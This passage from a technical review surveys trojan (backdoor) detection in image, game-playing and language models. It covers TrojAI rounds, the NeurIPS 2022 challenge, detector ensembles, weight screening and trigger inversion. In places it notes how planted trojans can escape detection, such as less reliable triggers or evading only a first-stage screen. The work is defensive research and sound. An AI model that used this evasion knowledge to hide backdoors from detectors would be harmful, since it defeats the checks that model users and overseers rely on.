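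The analysis also requires someone to recognise the right tokens. Kruger ran it on model 1 and saw many full stops and Os, but dismissed them as noise. The word "October" seemed more meaningful, so Kruger submitted "Current date: October 2025" as the trigger. With that date in its instructions, the model agreed to write "I hate you" 100 times, which it normally refused to do. Kruger later attributed this to the model's ordinary tendency to go along with whatever its instructions suggested, rather than to a trojan.

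Careful checks did not always expose such mistakes. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* used GCG to find strings that made the large models repeat particular words, such as "ODE" for model 1, and then tried to get each model's word from the other models and from the original DeepSeek-V3. These searches found no equally good triggers, which seemed to confirm that the strings activated planted trojans. But model 1's trojan had nothing to do with repeating "ODE". The checks had found a real difference between the models, but fine-tuning can also create unintended differences.

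## Combining several detectors

Most winning entries at NeurIPS 2022 used more than one method. Mazeika and colleagues report that teams generally used different methods for different image datasets and network architectures. In TrojAI, researchers also trained classifiers on reconstructed triggers and merged the outputs of detectors from several teams. A detector can also check a model's weights quickly, then run a slow search for a trigger only if the weights look suspicious.

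### A separate detector for each kind of model

A defender can see a model's architecture and what inputs it takes, so a program can use these to send each model to the detector that works best on models of that kind. A team chooses the detectors by testing each method on labelled models of every kind.

Exness probably did something like this in the detection track. Its layer statistics worked well on the networks for digits and everyday objects, so it may have relied more on trigger inversion for the traffic-sign networks. Exness says its team members worked on separate ideas and met regularly to compare and combine their solutions. The company does not say whether its three solutions handled different networks or whether the team averaged them.

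Less is public about the next two teams, HRI and QCRI. HRI's approach included trigger inversion, but Mazeika and colleagues do not describe QCRI's method. The rules on the contest's website required winners to share their code with the organisers but only encouraged them to publish it.

Scores from separate detectors must be comparable. Suppose one detector gives clean digit networks 0.1 and trojaned ones 0.4, while another gives clean traffic-sign networks 0.6 and trojaned ones 0.9. Each has an AUROC of 1.0 on its own networks. But in a test set with equal numbers of all four groups, every clean traffic-sign network scores above every trojaned digit network. A quarter of the pairs of clean and trojaned networks are in the wrong order, so the overall AUROC is 0.75. A team could fix this by ranking the networks for each image collection separately. The NeurIPS rules allowed entrants to use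 statistics from the whole test set, but a defender with one suspicious model has no such set to rank it against.

Splitting the models by kind leaves each classifier with less training data. In round 9, this left Peraton's linear classifiers with only about 23 training models each.

A program can't choose a detector by type of trigger, because the trigger is unknown. Zhang, who took part in TrojAI, describes a detector with one stage for polygon triggers and another for Instagram-style filters. Such a detector has to check for both and then interpret the results together.

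### A classifier trained on reconstructed triggers

SRI's TopoTrigger uses a trained classifier to decide whether a model has a trojan. It first reconstructs several different triggers for the model, then runs the classifier on the whole collection. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection*, added the classifier because the trigger search also finds adversarial noise and changes to the main object in the picture, both of which can change a clean model's answer.

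The second stage first turns each reconstructed patch into a list of numbers. These measure how strongly the patch changes the model's answer, how much it differs from the other patches, how much of the image it covers, where it is, how far it spreads, and the number and sizes of its separate pieces.

Models with more classes produce more triggers, so the classifier has to accept any number of lists. If *v*ᵢ is the list for trigger *i* and the model has *n* triggers, its trojan score is

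*s* = *g*[(1/*n*) Σᵢ *h*(*v*ᵢ)],

where *h* and *g* are small neural networks. The first network processes each trigger separately, and the second classifies the average of the results. With three triggers per class, a model with five classes gives 15 lists and one with 25 classes gives 75, but both end up as a single average of the same length. Averaging could hide one real trigger among 75, so *h* has to learn to respond strongly to suspicious triggers and weakly to the rest.

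Colour filters have no shape, so TopoTrigger reconstructs them separately from patches and describes each filter by its effect on 16 sample combinations of colour and position. The filter turns each sample into a new colour made of three numbers, giving 48 numbers per filter. The detector averages these numbers across filters, joins them to the average for patches and passes both to the final network.

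Hu and colleagues trained and tested TopoTrigger separately on NIST's training models for each of rounds 1 to 4, and its AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.92. In round 4, replacing the trained classifier with an outlier test based on the median absolute deviation lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.63. Five older detectors scored between 0.52 and 0.58 with the same test. TopoTrigger's better triggers therefore helped a little on their own, but most of its advantage depended on the classifier.

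The classifier's performance depended on the number of labelled models. In round 4, its AUROC was 0.77 with 25 models, 0.84 with 100 and 0.92 with 800. Better triggers partly made up for a shortage of labels. With 25 models, removing the penalty that keeps the triggers different from each other lowered the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.68.

A detector can reach this accuracy without a trained classifier. Hu and colleagues compare their results with the published figures for K-Arm, which instead uses a fixed size limit and a symmetry check. Both methods classified 89–91% of the models correctly in each of the four rounds, although the tests differed slightly.

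### Why averaging needs different mistakes

Merging the final scores of several detectors requires less knowledge of how they work. The simplest way is to average their probabilities. The table gives an example with three trojaned models, so a probability below 0.5 is a mistake.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Detector 2 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
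| Detector 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.46 |

Each detector misclassifies one model, but the average classifies all three correctly because the two correct detectors outweigh the wrong one. If all three detectors had given the same answers as detector 1, the average would also have misclassified model C, and the cross-entropy would still be 0.65.

Reese and colleagues explain the potential benefit with the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If jurors decide independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. For example, a majority of 17 independent detectors, each right 80% of the time, would be right 99.7% of the time.

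A simple vote can't correct mistakes that most of the detectors make, and TrojAI's detectors made many of the same mistakes. For 36 of the 252 clean test models in round 5 (14%), at least half of the teams' best detectors were wrong. If five detectors had each misclassified 10% of the clean models independently, three or more of them would have been wrong on less than 1% of the models.

### Stacking detectors in nine TrojAI rounds

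Stacking trains a second model to combine the detectors' outputs, so it can give some detectors more weight than others. Reese and colleagues tested it on rounds 1 to 9, using probabilities the detectors had already produced for the leaderboard. They treated every submission as a separate detector and kept those with a cross-entropy below 0.44 on the test models, which left 5 to 20 per round. They fitted the combination to each round's test models and scored it on the holdout models.

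They tried two ways of combining the probabilities. LASSO uses a weighted sum,

*p* = *b* + Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*p*ⱼ,

where *p*ⱼ is the probability from detector *j*. Training chooses the weights *w*ⱼ and the constant *b* to match the correct labels, with a penalty on the sizes of the weights. The penalty sets some weights to exactly zero, which removes those detectors. The other method keeps all the detectors, compresses their probabilities into a smaller set of combined scores and fits a support vector machine (SVM) to these.

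The table gives cross-entropy on the holdout models. Results on the test models look much better, but the ensembles were trained using those models' labels.

| Round | Detectors | Best single detector | LASSO | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.23 (IceTorch) | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.38 (Purdue) | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 17 | 0.29 (Purdue) | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.32 (Purdue) | 0.25 | 0.26 |
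| 5 | 20 | 0.24 (Perspecta, PL-GIFT) | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.30 (Purdue) | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.32 (Purdue) | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.40 (ICSI) | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 13 | 0.39 (Purdue) | 0.49 | 0.61 |

At least one ensemble beat the best single detector in five rounds. The better ensemble lowered the cross-entropy by 22–42% in rounds 3, 4, 5 and 7, but by only 2% in round 1. Both ensembles did worse than the best single detector in rounds 2, 6, 8 and 9. (The discussion by Reese and colleagues counts round 6 as a success, which contradicts their own table.)

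The comparison is slightly unfair to the ensembles, because nobody could have known in advance which detector would do best on the holdout models. But the ensembles would still have lost the same four comparisons against the detector that did best on the test models.

Reese and colleagues suggest that the ensembles overfitted and that the detectors were too similar. Every round had at least two detectors whose probabilities were almost perfectly correlated, as expected when a team submits several versions of the same program. However, the average correlation doesn't explain which rounds went badly. On the test models, it was lowest (0.69) in round 6, where both ensembles lost, and was 0.86 in round 7, where both gained a lot. Some correlation also results from accuracy. If half the models have trojans, two yes-or-no detectors that are each right 90% of the time will have a correlation of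 0.64 even if their mistakes are independent.

How well the individual detectors' scores held up on the holdout models is a better clue to why the ensembles lost. In the four rounds where they lost, the detector that led on the test models had a cross-entropy 16–42% higher on the holdout models. In rounds 1, 4, 5 and 7, the difference was less than 9% in either direction. Teams could tune their detectors to the test models through repeated submissions, and stacking gave more weight to detectors that had done well on those models. If some of that success came from tuning, the ensemble would have given too much weight to the wrong detectors.

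Some of the gain in the successful rounds may come from better-calibrated probabilities, since adding a second model can lower cross-entropy just by making overconfident answers less extreme. Reese and colleagues do not give AUROCs that would settle this.

### Random forests in rounds 3 and 6

A second study in the same report used random forests to combine the detectors. It covered only rounds 3 and 6, with the same 17 detectors for round 3 and the same 7 for round 6. It again fitted each ensemble to the test models and scored it on the holdout models.

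A decision tree can use one detector's score differently depending on another detector's score. One tree for round 3 first checked a detector from team A that output only 0.1 or 0.9. If the output was 0.1, the tree checked a detector from team C and classified the model as clean if that score was 0.67 or less. Of the 136 models that met both conditions during training, 130 were clean. If the first detector output 0.9, the tree instead checked a detector from team B, and a very low score there could reverse the first result. Single trees overfitted, so the researchers averaged 1,024 of them, each trained on a different random sample of the models.

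The table compares the cross-entropy of these forests with the earlier results.

| Combination | Round 3 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, all detectors | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Random forest, selected detectors | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Random forest, team A only | 0.30 | – |
| Random forest, team B only | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Random forest, team C only | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| LASSO | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| SVM | 0.23 | 0.34 |
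| Best single detector | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Forests that used several teams' detectors had about half the cross-entropy of the best single detector in round 3 and about two-thirds of it in round 6. Better calibration can't explain all of this improvement, because a forest limited to one team's detectors can also recalibrate their probabilities, yet its cross-entropy in round 3 was 0.23, compared with 0.15 for the forest that used several teams. This gap suggests that the teams' detectors made different mistakes, so combining them helped.

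Round 6 shows how much the method of combination matters. LASSO and the SVM did worse than the best single detector, while the random forest did much better with the same seven detectors and the same models. The detectors complemented each other in that round, but the first study's methods did not benefit from this.

The researchers also looked for smaller ensembles, since a defender would have to run every detector in the ensemble on each new model. They measured the distance between two detectors as 1 minus Kendall's τ_b, a rank correlation that compares how the detectors order each pair of models. For example, one detector might give four models scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4, while another gives them 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7. Both put the models in the same order, so the distance is zero and a decision tree could split the models the same way with either one.

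The researchers grouped nearby detectors, took the best from each group and removed any whose outputs they could shuffle without much effect on accuracy. In round 3, this procedure initially kept too few of team A's detectors. Detectors with only two or three possible answers tend to look close together even when they are useful in different ways, so the researchers tried adding two more from that team and kept one. The final ensembles used five of the 17 detectors in round 3 and four of the seven in round 6.

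In round 3, the smaller ensemble was as good as the full one. In round 6, it was slightly worse on average but more reliable. Over 1,000 repetitions of the experiment on random subsets of the models, the full ensemble's worst cross-entropy was 0.50, compared with 0.33 for the smaller one.

Both ensemble studies tested their combinations only on rounds they were fitted to. The studies reused old leaderboard outputs, and testing on another round would have required running the same detectors on that round's models. TopoTrigger's tests also stayed within each round. The final round at NeurIPS 2022 used new trojans, and Exness came third with an AUROC of 0.997. But all the networks in that round were digit classifiers, so a program that chose its method according to the image collection might have needed only one of its methods.

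Both studies also trained the ensembles on labels that the teams never had. In round 6, NIST released 48 labelled models for training, while the ensembles learned from the labels of 480 test models. A defender would need a similar set of labelled models to train an ensemble, and some of the single detectors might also have improved with that many examples.

### Screening weights before searching for triggers

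Reese and colleagues describe weight analysis as fast, and trigger inversion as more powerful but requiring much more computation. This suggests using them in sequence. A weight classifier first scores every model, and trigger inversion runs only on models that score above a threshold. The defender flags a model if inversion finds a convincing trigger, which also demonstrates the trojan.

Suppose a company has 10,000 models, of which 100 have trojans. The screen selects 90% of the trojaned models and 10% of the clean ones for inversion. Of those, inversion flags 90% of the trojaned models and 10% of the clean ones. Inversion takes five minutes per model, and the two methods' errors are independent.

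| | Inversion alone | Screen, then inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Models searched | 10,000 | 1,080 |
| Search time | 833 hours | 90 hours |
| Trojaned models flagged | 90 | 81 |
| Clean models flagged | 990 | 99 |

The sequence cuts search time by almost 90% and false alarms by 90%, but it misses nine more trojans. More false alarms would remain if both methods tended to flag the same clean models.

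The time saved depends on how well the screen separates trojaned models from clean ones. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, a screen with an AUROC of 0.99 can send 90% of the trojaned models to the search along with only about 2% of the clean ones. ICSI's weight statistics reached that AUROC in several rounds. The same method had an AUROC of 0.72 on botnet traffic, where sending 90% of the trojaned models to the search would mean also sending about two-thirds of the clean ones. Weight analysis gets worse on large models, where a good screen would save the most time because each search takes longest.

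Experiments with K-Arm support a similar idea within a single model, since screening target labels made the search much faster with almost no loss of accuracy. A weight test could help in the same way if it identified a likely target label, as the final-layer test by Fields and colleagues does. Inversion could then start with that label.

An attacker who knows about the sequence has to evade only the screen, because the defender never searches models that the screen clears. The defender could reduce this risk by also searching a random sample of the cleared models.

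## How detectors performed on rounds they were not built for

Most of the scores reported so far come from detectors that teams prepared for the round being scored. Defenders need to check models from outside the competitions, so it matters whether a detector also works on unfamiliar models. A claim that a detector transfers can mean three things. The team may have run the finished detector on new models without changing its trained parameters or thresholds, retrained the same method on labelled models from the new round, or built a new detector that keeps only the underlying idea, such as searching for a trigger.

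These results are not equally useful to a defender. ICSI's weight statistics had an AUROC of 0.99 on both PDF malware detectors and lava-crossing agents, but ICSI trained a separate classifier for each. To get the same result, a defender would need a labelled collection of models like the suspicious one. Only tests of unchanged detectors show how well detection works without such a collection.

### Unchanged detectors on other traffic-sign rounds

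In the most direct test, TrojAI's evaluation teams ran each detector submitted for round 2, 3 or 4 on the models from the other two rounds. All three rounds used traffic-sign classifiers. The teams could not test more widely because a detector built for one task usually can't run on models for another.

Reese and colleagues show the cross-entropies as colour maps and describe them in words. The table condenses their descriptions. "Weak" means that a team's detectors kept a little of their performance.

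| Detectors built for | Team | On round 2 | On round 3 | On round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | Purdue | Good | Weak | Poor |
| Round 2 | SRI | Good | Weak | Weak |
| Round 3 | Arm and UCSD | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Round 3 | SRI | Weak | Fairly good | Weak |
| Round 3 | Purdue | Good for several detectors | Good | Poor |
| Round 4 | SRI | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Round 4 | Purdue | Good for some detectors | Fair | Good |

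No team's detectors did well on any round later than the one they were built for, which is the situation a defender faces when a new kind of trojan appears. The evaluation teams had expected detectors to become more general as their developers saw more kinds of models. They concluded that Purdue's did, and counted this as a success for the programme. But all of Purdue's improvement was on earlier rounds, whose models the team had already had a chance to study.

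Purdue's AUROC for trigger inversion stayed between 0.90 and 0.92 in the first four rounds, but the team submitted new detectors for each round, and its older ones did worse on later rounds. The steady scores are therefore probably largely due to adjustments between rounds.

The test may exaggerate the failures because it used cross-entropy, which penalises poorly calibrated probabilities even if a detector still ranks the models correctly. A few labelled models would be enough to correct the probabilities. Reese and colleagues do not give the AUROCs, which would show whether a detector was only poorly calibrated or could no longer tell trojaned models from clean ones.

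The evaluation teams also looked for overfitting within round 4 by running that round's detectors on the training, test and holdout models. Purdue's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models but poorly on the other two sets. The fifth did worse on the training models but better on the other sets, and was the first to pass the round. SRI's last submission likewise did better on the test and holdout models and worse on the training models.

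In round 4, detectors did not score much better on the test models than on the holdout models, so the evaluation teams found no sign that competitors had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions. That conclusion may not apply to other rounds, since the leading detectors in several of them did clearly worse on the holdout models.

The evaluation teams later tried to repeat the cross-round test by running older image detectors on the round 11 models. The detectors could not load the models because PyTorch, the software library used for the models, had since changed.

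### New triggers and weaker trojans

The traffic-sign rounds differed from each other in several ways at once, whereas Huster and colleagues changed only the trigger. They trained 400 small networks to classify pictures of clothing from the public Fashion-MNIST collection. Some networks were clean, some had a checkerboard trigger that changes the picture very little in total, and some had a faint watermark that changes no single pixel by much.

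The researchers trained their linear weight classifier on clean networks and networks with one kind of trigger, then tested it, unchanged, on other clean networks and networks with the other kind. The table gives the AUROC for two architectures, with and without sorting each block of weights by size.

| Architecture | Trigger in training | Trigger in test | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
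| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

With sorting, the classifier had clearly learned something that both kinds of trojan have in common. The low scores without sorting are weak evidence about transfer, because the unsorted version also did very poorly on these networks when the trigger stayed the same. All the networks had started from random weights, so their hidden units were in different orders.

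This is good evidence that a weight classifier can recognise a trojan with an unfamiliar trigger. However, the clean networks in training and testing came from the same source, and all the networks shared the same task and architecture.

TrojAI's evaluation teams also tested detectors on trojans that worked less reliably. NIST had trained some models for rounds 15 and 19 but left them out because their triggers failed too often. In round 15, on question answering, a trojaned model qualified only if its answers to triggered questions scored above 0.75 for similarity to the attacker's target. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4.

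The evaluation teams ran every detector submitted for round 15 up to March 2024 on the rejected models and the original clean models. The median drop in AUROC was less than 0.05. The detectors that did best on the original models did not drop noticeably more than the others. An attacker could not have evaded most of these detectors just by accepting a less reliable trojan.

In round 19, by contrast, four teams each had a detector with an AUROC of 1.00 on the original language models, whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time, but these detectors varied widely on 12 models with less reliable triggers. The worst performed close to chance. Reese and colleagues do not name the teams, but Purdue and SRI both had perfect scores in that round, so BAIT and SRI's memorisation detector were probably among the four.

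BAIT's guarantee is weaker for triggers that work less often, which is one reason to expect it to have trouble detecting them. In the earlier Llama 3 example, reducing the trigger's success rate from 80% to 30% would lower the bound from 0.94 to 0.70 for the second token of the planted reply and from 0.78 to 0.27 for the tenth. The actual probabilities could be higher, but both bounds would be far below BAIT's detection threshold of 0.9.

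### The final round at NeurIPS 2022

The final round of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge tested detectors on 1,000 digit classifiers. Mazeika and colleagues trained the classifiers and planted trojans in half of them using the method of NJUST, a team from the evasive track. The table compares the results with those from the main detection track, which also included classifiers for everyday objects and traffic signs.

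| Entry | Detection track | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| Di Tang | – | 1.00 |
| Indiana (IUB) | – | 1.00 |
| Exness | 0.9998 | 0.997 |
| Neural Cleanse (baseline) | 0.737 | 0.603 |
| MNTD (baseline) | 0.634 | 0.498 |
| ABS (baseline) | 0.629 | 0.490 |

The winning scores in the final round show that the top three detectors transferred to NJUST's trojans. Under the contest's published rules, entrants received no training data for the round and had to reuse their existing detectors without modification. The organisers also checked the winning teams' code against the rules. These restrictions matter because entrants with labelled examples of NJUST's trojans could have retrained their detectors.

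The detectors' designers did have relevant data and experience, though. The detection track had supplied about 250 labelled digit classifiers with the same architecture and the same two types of trigger as the final round, so only the way of planting the trojan was new. Entrants in the evasive track had also trained their own hard-to-detect digit classifiers and received clean ones for comparison. Di Tang, who won that track, could have used that experience to design a detector. The contest banned entrants from training extra trojaned networks for the detection and analysis tracks, but Mazeika and colleagues do not say whether a detector for the final round could learn from networks made for the evasive track.

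Exness is the clearest case of transfer because it had already won the detection track and its score barely fell. On the new networks, it ranked about 750 of the 250,000 pairs of trojaned and clean networks in the wrong order.

Mazeika and colleagues describe the source of these trojans inconsistently, calling NJUST's method the winning one in some places and one of the top three in another. Their results table ranks Di Tang first in the evasive track, with a highest baseline AUROC of 0.493 compared with 0.526 for NJUST. They do not explain why they used the runner-up's method. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, given that each entry had only 200 trojaned networks, so using NJUST's method probably did not make the final round much easier. It also avoided a conflict, because Di Tang would otherwise have been detecting trojans made with Di Tang's own method.

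### Lava agents and language models without retuning

TrojAI has two more reports of detectors that worked on a new version of a task without tuning. SRI and Boston University's Jacobian detector for game-playing agents had an AUROC of 0.99 in round 14 and 0.98 in an early version of round 16, where the lava was scattered at random.

Reese and colleagues do not say outright whether the researchers retrained the detector's classifier on round 16 agents. The researchers probably did not, because NIST opened the round with only one example agent. The weight classifiers that teams retrained for round 16 scored lower than this detector. The researchers expect their detector to work across trigger types as well as environments, but their reported tests cover only two versions of the same game.

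A team at Purdue built BAIT during the first version of round 19. When NIST released a revised version, BAIT scored an AUROC of 1.00 on its first attempt, before Purdue could adjust it using feedback from the new test models. This was also the first submission from any team, and the next came weeks later.

Both versions of the round used the same kind of trojan, which gives a fixed reply to a fixed phrase. BAIT was less reliable in Microsoft's later tests, particularly on smaller models.

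### Rounds 10 and 13

Retraining gives a method a better chance because its classifier can learn what clean and trojaned models look like in the new round. TrojAI's two object-detection rounds show when retraining stops working. In round 10, all the models used one of two architectures and were trained on the same image collection, while round 13 had three architectures and several image collections. According to Huster and colleagues, round 13's training and test models also had different distributions and triggers.

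Each entry in the table gives the AUROC followed by the cross-entropy.

| Detector | Round 10 | Round 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Peraton, linear weights | 0.96 / 0.26 | 0.52 / 1.14 |
| ICSI, weight statistics | – | 0.75 / 0.64 |
| SRI, weight histograms | 0.88 / 0.45 | – |
| SRI, gradient histograms | – | 0.51 / 0.76 |
| SRI, confusion between objects | – | 0.76 / 0.59 |
| Purdue, ODSCAN | 0.95 / 0.21 | 0.93 / 0.28 |

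The linear method fell from joint first place to chance-level performance. Its cross-entropy of 1.14 shows that it often assigned high probability to the wrong answer. Huster and colleagues tried seven versions of the method, including several with sorted weights, and none had an AUROC above 0.56.

The researchers had retrained the classifier on round 13's labelled models, as they did in every round, and tuned it on training models they had held out. This check works when the hidden models resemble the training models, but it can't reveal a change that appears only in the test set, and NIST tested the classifier on a different population of models.

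ICSI's statistics and SRI's confusion-based classifier did better than chance, and the difference between 0.75 and 0.76 is too small to matter. ICSI's detector took 34 hours to process the round because it computed singular values for a very large number of weight blocks. It took less than an hour for each of the other rounds ICSI reported.

The other detectors did no better. The evaluation teams selected detectors with an AUROC of at least 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5 for further study. Seventy detectors from ten teams qualified in round 10, but only ten detectors, all from Purdue, qualified in round 13.

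ODSCAN searches each model for a trigger instead of learning from labelled models, so a difference between the training and test sets can't cause errors in the same way. However, Purdue designed its polygon-shaped masks to handle triggers like those in round 13, which often worked only in the right shape, and its developers evaluated it on the training models from both rounds. The result shows that trigger inversion could work on unfamiliar test models once Purdue had adapted it to the task, but it isn't an example of an unchanged detector working on a new round.

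### Retraining for other contests and tasks

The linear weight method had mixed success when Huster and colleagues applied it to the NeurIPS 2022 networks. The test labels were not public, so they used the training networks and held out a tenth for each trial. The table shows the AUROCs.

| Networks | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Everyday objects, 10 classes | 0.71 | 1.00 |
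| Everyday objects, 100 classes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |

The unsorted version did very well in TrojAI, but retraining it was not enough for three of the four groups. Sorting solved most of the problem, though it required knowing that these networks had started from random weights.

Sorting is not always the safer choice. In one set of tests on TrojAI's round 11, whose models came from common reference models, sorting lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one architecture and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another. But on the leaderboard for the same round, the AUROC was 0.99 both with and without sorting.

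Retraining also needs enough labelled models. Huster and colleagues found that about 50 were usually necessary, although 20 were enough for the Fashion-MNIST networks. Most of TrojAI's later rounds had at least that many, but round 19 had only two.

Results varied widely between two related malware detection tasks. In round 17, on Android malware, three detectors submitted as "Perspecta" averaged an AUROC of 0.998. In August 2024, NIST held a round on Windows malware, and no team's detectors met the usual standard. After the evaluation teams relaxed it, the four Perspecta detectors that qualified averaged an AUROC of 0.72. Their average cross-entropy was 0.68, about the same as guessing.

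New games were less of an obstacle. In September 2024, agents had to complete a memory task, and 17 detectors from five teams averaged an AUROC of 0.95. A month later, eight detectors from four teams averaged 0.95 on agents from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated environments. These averages leave out detectors that did not meet the standard, and Reese and colleagues do not identify the methods. The results show that several teams could produce a good detector for a new game, but not how much of an older detector they reused.

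### Rebuilding trigger inversion

Trigger inversion had failures on later traffic-sign rounds, but researchers have extended it to several kinds of model by redesigning the search for each. K-Arm searches for patches on images, PICCOLO for words in text, and ODSCAN for patches that change an object detector's boxes. BAIT reconstructs the planted reply instead of the trigger.

In Purdue's own comparisons, simpler adaptations of image scanners to object detection did far worse than ODSCAN, and simpler adaptations of older trigger searches to language models did far worse than BAIT. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* also warns that methods for image classifiers can't be ported directly to language models.

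Detectors needed another redesign for models that combine images and text. SRI's team studied trojans that activate only when one trigger appears in the picture and another in the accompanying question. Searching for either trigger alone fails, so the team's method, TIJO, searches for both at the same time.

The structure of these models makes a joint search difficult. An object detector converts the picture into a list of features for each object, and a second network then combines these with the text. The conversion happens in advance, so gradients from the final answer can't reach the pixels. TIJO therefore reconstructs the visual trigger as a change to the object features. It adds the same change to every detected object, replaces tokens in the text to find the text trigger, and repeats the search for every possible answer. Reese and colleagues report that this raised the AUROC from 0.6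 to 0.92 on a public collection of such models.

Other researchers tried to make one search work for many types of trigger. UNICORN, a method for image classifiers, learns a transformation of the image along with the trigger. For example, a trigger that looks irregular in the pixels might be a simple replacement of part of the image's frequencies, and UNICORN can search for it there. In tests with nine architectures and eight kinds of attack, its reconstructed triggers worked 95.6% of the time on average. Because this measures only how well UNICORN reconstructs existing triggers, it doesn't show how often UNICORN would find an equally effective one in a clean model.

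### Was trigger inversion the most successful approach?

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's rounds, especially as models grew larger. That description is reasonable if success means winning with a detector adapted to each round. Purdue's inversion detectors had AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.94 in each of the first nine rounds, across images and several text tasks, and ODSCAN was the only method to do well in round 13.

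Without modification, however, weight classifiers recognised a new type of trigger on Fashion-MNIST and trojans planted by a new method at NeurIPS. On those NeurIPS trojans, Neural Cleanse, an inversion method, had an AUROC of only 0.60. Purdue's traffic-sign detectors, also unchanged, did poorly on the next rounds. No experiment has tested a strong inversion detector and a strong weight classifier, both unchanged, on the same unfamiliar models, so nobody knows which would do better. Reese and colleagues acknowledge in the same summary that moving a technique to a new domain took teams significant work.

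The claim about larger models depends mostly on round 19, which had 12 test models. BAIT had a perfect score there, but so did SRI's memorisation detector, which does not use trigger inversion. Six months later, NIST held its round on language models tuned to follow instructions, with 136 test models. Every detector submitted to that round had an AUROC below 0.6 and a cross-entropy above 1.0.

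## Features of the benchmarks that winning detectors relied on

Contest organisers trained hundreds of similar models for each round, and a detector can score well by picking up regularities in that training. Some of these regularities, such as a shared starting model, also occur outside the contests, but others would be absent from models a defender got elsewhere.

### Starting weights

The linear method of Huster and colleagues suits models fine-tuned from a common source. It generally needed sorting to work well on the NeurIPS 2022 networks, which started from random weights, but sorting made it worse on some fine-tuned models from round 11.

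The leaderboard results are less clear. In the table, the "sorted" column shows results when each tensor is divided by its own standard deviation, as in the standard method. The last column shows results when all of a model's weights are divided by a single standard deviation.

| Round | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted | Sorted, one scale per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | Pre-trained | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
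| 11, traffic signs | Pre-trained | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 15, question answering | Pre-trained | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 14, lava | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16, scattered lava | Random | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

Sorting substantially reduced performance only in round 15, where the different scaling recovered most of the loss. This may be because giving every tensor the same spread hides which tensors changed most during fine-tuning. The unsorted classifier can still use the positions of the changed weights, but sorting removes that information too.

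The lava agents started from random weights, yet the unsorted classifier did at least as well on them as the sorted one. This may be because every trojaned agent learned the same bad behaviour, walking into lava. Each action's output has a fixed place in the network, so a change that favours certain actions could appear in the same rows of weights whatever the order of the hidden units. In the NeurIPS networks, by contrast, each trojan had a random target label. This explanation is untested, and it does not account for the NeurIPS networks with 100 classes, on which the unsorted classifier also scored 1.00.

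Reese and colleagues say that TrojAI trained models from scratch whenever possible, because detection is significantly easier when all the models are fine-tuned from one source. They think weight analysis suits fine-tuned models and trigger inversion works better on models trained from scratch. The scores don't closely match this pattern. ODSCAN came first in round 13 and BAIT had a perfect score in round 19, both on fine-tuned models, while weight classifiers reached 0.99 or more on the round 14 agents.

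Having the source model is a fairly realistic advantage. The programme's scenario was an attacker who downloads a model from a public library such as Hugging Face, fine-tunes a trojan into it and uploads the result under a similar name. A defender could often find the original, but would be much less likely to have dozens of labelled models fine-tuned from it, or the sibling models whose embeddings the SaTML winners compared.

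### Labelled models

A shortage of labelled models only partly explains the linear method's poor performance in round 9. When Huster and colleagues added the released test models, each classifier had roughly 90 models to learn from, but the average AUROC was still only 0.77.

More models did not reliably improve scores in other rounds either. The linear method scored 0.97 in Round 15, which supplied 40 models per architecture, but 0.89 in Round 16, which supplied 111.

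Meta-classifiers also need labelled models that resemble the ones under test. In their part of the final report, the Purdue researchers say that round 10 favoured meta-classifiers because its models were so uniform. The researchers had an interest in saying this because their own method, ODSCAN, competed with meta-classifiers, but the failure of the linear classifier in the more varied round 13 supports their claim.

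Trigger inversion needs far fewer labels, but it still requires setting thresholds, such as K-Arm's limit on trigger size. Some later TrojAI rounds released only one clean and one trojaned model to test whether teams could calibrate a general detector from them.

### Spare capacity

If trojans hide in a network's spare capacity, as ICSI believes, they should be easier to detect when the network has a harder task.

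Two groups of NeurIPS networks allow a rough check of the capacity argument. Both used the same kind of residual network, but one group classified 10 kinds of everyday object and the other 100. The unsorted linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.71 on the first group and 1.00 on the second. This difference is expected under the capacity argument, because telling 100 classes apart leaves less room for a trojan. However, sorting raised the first score to 1.00 as well, so the 10-class networks also contained clear evidence of their trojans, which the unsorted classifier could not use.

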